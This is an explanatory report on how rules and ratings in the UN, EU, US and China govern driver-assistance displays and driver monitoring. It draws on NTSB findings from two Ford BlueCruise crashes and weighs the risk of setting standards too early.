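UN Regulations 157 and 171 standardise parts of how a car communicates with its driver, but neither prescribes a complete display. Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. The car must show clearly whether the system is active and check that the driver is available to take over. A take-over request must include a picture of hands and a steering wheel. If the driver does not respond, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before it starts slowing to a stop. Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to issue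 escalating prompts, and it forbids manufacturers to describe a system in a way that misleads customers about what it can do.

| Rule or rating | Main requirement for drivers' attention or understanding | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Clear mode, driver availability, take-over request | In force since January 2021 |
| UN Regulation 171 | Attention prompts, no misleading descriptions | In force since September 2024 |
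| European Union | Warnings for distracted drivers | New models since 2024, all new cars since July 2026 |
| Euro NCAP | Eye-tracking monitor for a top rating | Voluntary |
| United States | No federal standard for Level 2 driver monitoring | NTSB called for one in March 2026 |
| China | Limits on advertising, draft standard for Level 2 | Regulators were considering tighter oversight in July 2026 |

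In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle standards approved new rules for automated driving systems, Reuters reports. Approval of individual systems remains contentious. A Swedish transport authority recommended voting against a Europe-wide release of Tesla's supervised self-driving software unless the company removed the software's ability to exceed speed limits.

The United States relies much more on recalls and voluntary ratings. Its transport department has issued four versions of a policy on automated vehicles. The NTSB, which can only recommend changes, points out that these versions address only Levels 3 to 5, although the systems most people can buy are Level 2. NHTSA has researched driver monitoring but has not set a standard for it, and in 2025 it dropped a plan that could have required cars to record more about their automation before a crash.

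China acted sooner on the names carmakers use for driver-assistance systems. After a Xiaomi car crash killed three people in March 2025, the industry ministry told carmakers to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" to advertise assisted driving, and to control software updates more tightly. In September 2025 it published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems.

### Monitoring the driver

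Several of these rules try to control reliance directly. A driver monitoring system checks for signs of attention, warns a driver who shows none, and may eventually slow the car or withdraw the automation. This can work without changing the driver's trust, since a driver who is certain that the car will cope may still look ahead to stop the warning chimes.

How well a system monitors a driver's attention depends on what it measures. Early versions inferred attention from force on the steering wheel. Before a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes but detected force from the driver's hands for only 25 seconds. Cameras monitor attention more directly, but the two BlueCruise crashes show that drivers can also pass a camera's checks without paying attention.

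In San Antonio in February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph and killed the Honda's driver. In the last five seconds, the Ford driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and between and after those glances he looked at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system warned drivers only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, and each glance at the road restarted the count. A driver who kept alternating 1.4 seconds on the screen with 0.4 seconds on the road could spend 78% of the time looking away and never receive a warning.

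Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, uses a stricter test for its top ratings. The car must respond when the driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds within any 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The same driver would get a warning after about 13 seconds. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, which would also have exceeded the limit.

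In Philadelphia the following month, another Mach-E hit two stopped cars at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, killing both their drivers. The Mach-E's driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone, but the driver-monitoring camera recorded her as looking at the windscreen for the last five seconds. Investigators then tested a similar car with another driver sitting in the same position and holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The camera consistently classified looks at the phone as looks at the road.

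The NTSB listed overreliance on the automation among the causes of both crashes. It asked Ford to detect repeated short glances and phones in the driver's line of sight, and to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use. Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN report carried by the Texas television station KVIA. Ford's reply is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which was about the system's design. A separate investigation, which NHTSA opened in April 2024 and upgraded in January 2025, appears to be still open.

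The San Antonio driver received two reminders, 29 and eight seconds before the crash, and the Philadelphia driver received one, 26 seconds before. None of them restored enough attention. But investigators see only the cases in which reminders failed, so they cannot tell from these two crashes how many others reminders prevented.

Studies of ordinary driving are more representative. The NTSB cites a 2025 study by Alexandra Mueller and colleagues in which drivers using a system that required hands on the wheel received a first warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 60 mph. Drivers evidently responded well enough to carry on driving, but the reminders did not stop them from letting go again. Some may have been holding the wheel too lightly for the sensor to detect. On the Swedish test track, reminders ended most long glances away from the road but did not prevent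 the crashes. The evidence that reminders redirect people's eyes and hands for a while is therefore stronger than the evidence that they keep people ready to act.

Designers can also make it harder for drivers to stop paying attention. Some systems let the driver share the steering, and hold the lane less precisely as a result. The NTSB reports that this improves engagement because drivers can feel that the car is imperfect, which gives them a continual reason not to trust it too much. This approach only works if drivers have to keep their hands on the wheel. Ford's hands-free mode instead operates only on roads the company has mapped and approved, so drivers can't misuse it elsewhere.

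Trust may still affect how well these measures work. In another study by Mueller and colleagues, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their Level 2 car as self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% between manufacturers, and the more comfortable owners reported doing more non-driving activities. Different makes may attract different people, so car design may not explain the whole range. But a monitor that is adequate for owners who expect to supervise the car may be too weak for those who don't.

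### The risk of standardising too soon

Opponents of early standards fear that regulators will lock in a poor design. For example, if regulators had required every car to monitor drivers by measuring force on the steering wheel when that was the usual method, manufacturers would have had less reason to develop driver-facing cameras. This kind of mistake has happened in aviation, where the ambiguous TCAS instruction to "adjust vertical speed" was standard. The confusion it caused was therefore widespread, and airlines took years to replace the equipment.

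Supporters can reply that a rule can specify the result and leave the layout to the manufacturer. Euro NCAP sets a limit on looking away but lets carmakers decide where to put the camera and what the warning should sound like. The cockpit rules likewise require automation to behave predictably without dictating every mode. Under such rules, a carmaker that finds a better method can use it at once.

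Rules of this kind are only as good as the result they measure. A driver can meet a five-second limit on looking away by looking back for only 0.4 seconds. The IIHS and the magazine publisher Consumer Reports both rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors but disagreed about some other cars. Rules based only on results also would not help the person in the hire car much, since two excellent displays can use different symbols for the same thing.

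It makes sense to standardise features that are most useful when they are the same everywhere, such as the names of basic functions, the symbol for each mode and the signal to take over. For monitoring and the rest of the display, regulators could specify results and revise them as evidence improves. Binding law is not always necessary. NHTSA's voluntary 2013 guidelines on distracting devices became an accepted reference for the industry, according to the NTSB.

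Regulators would need to test even the common symbols before making them compulsory. They could put drivers in an unfamiliar car, change its mode without telling them and ask whether they or the car was steering. If one in five got it wrong, the symbol would not be ready, however many manufacturers had agreed on it.
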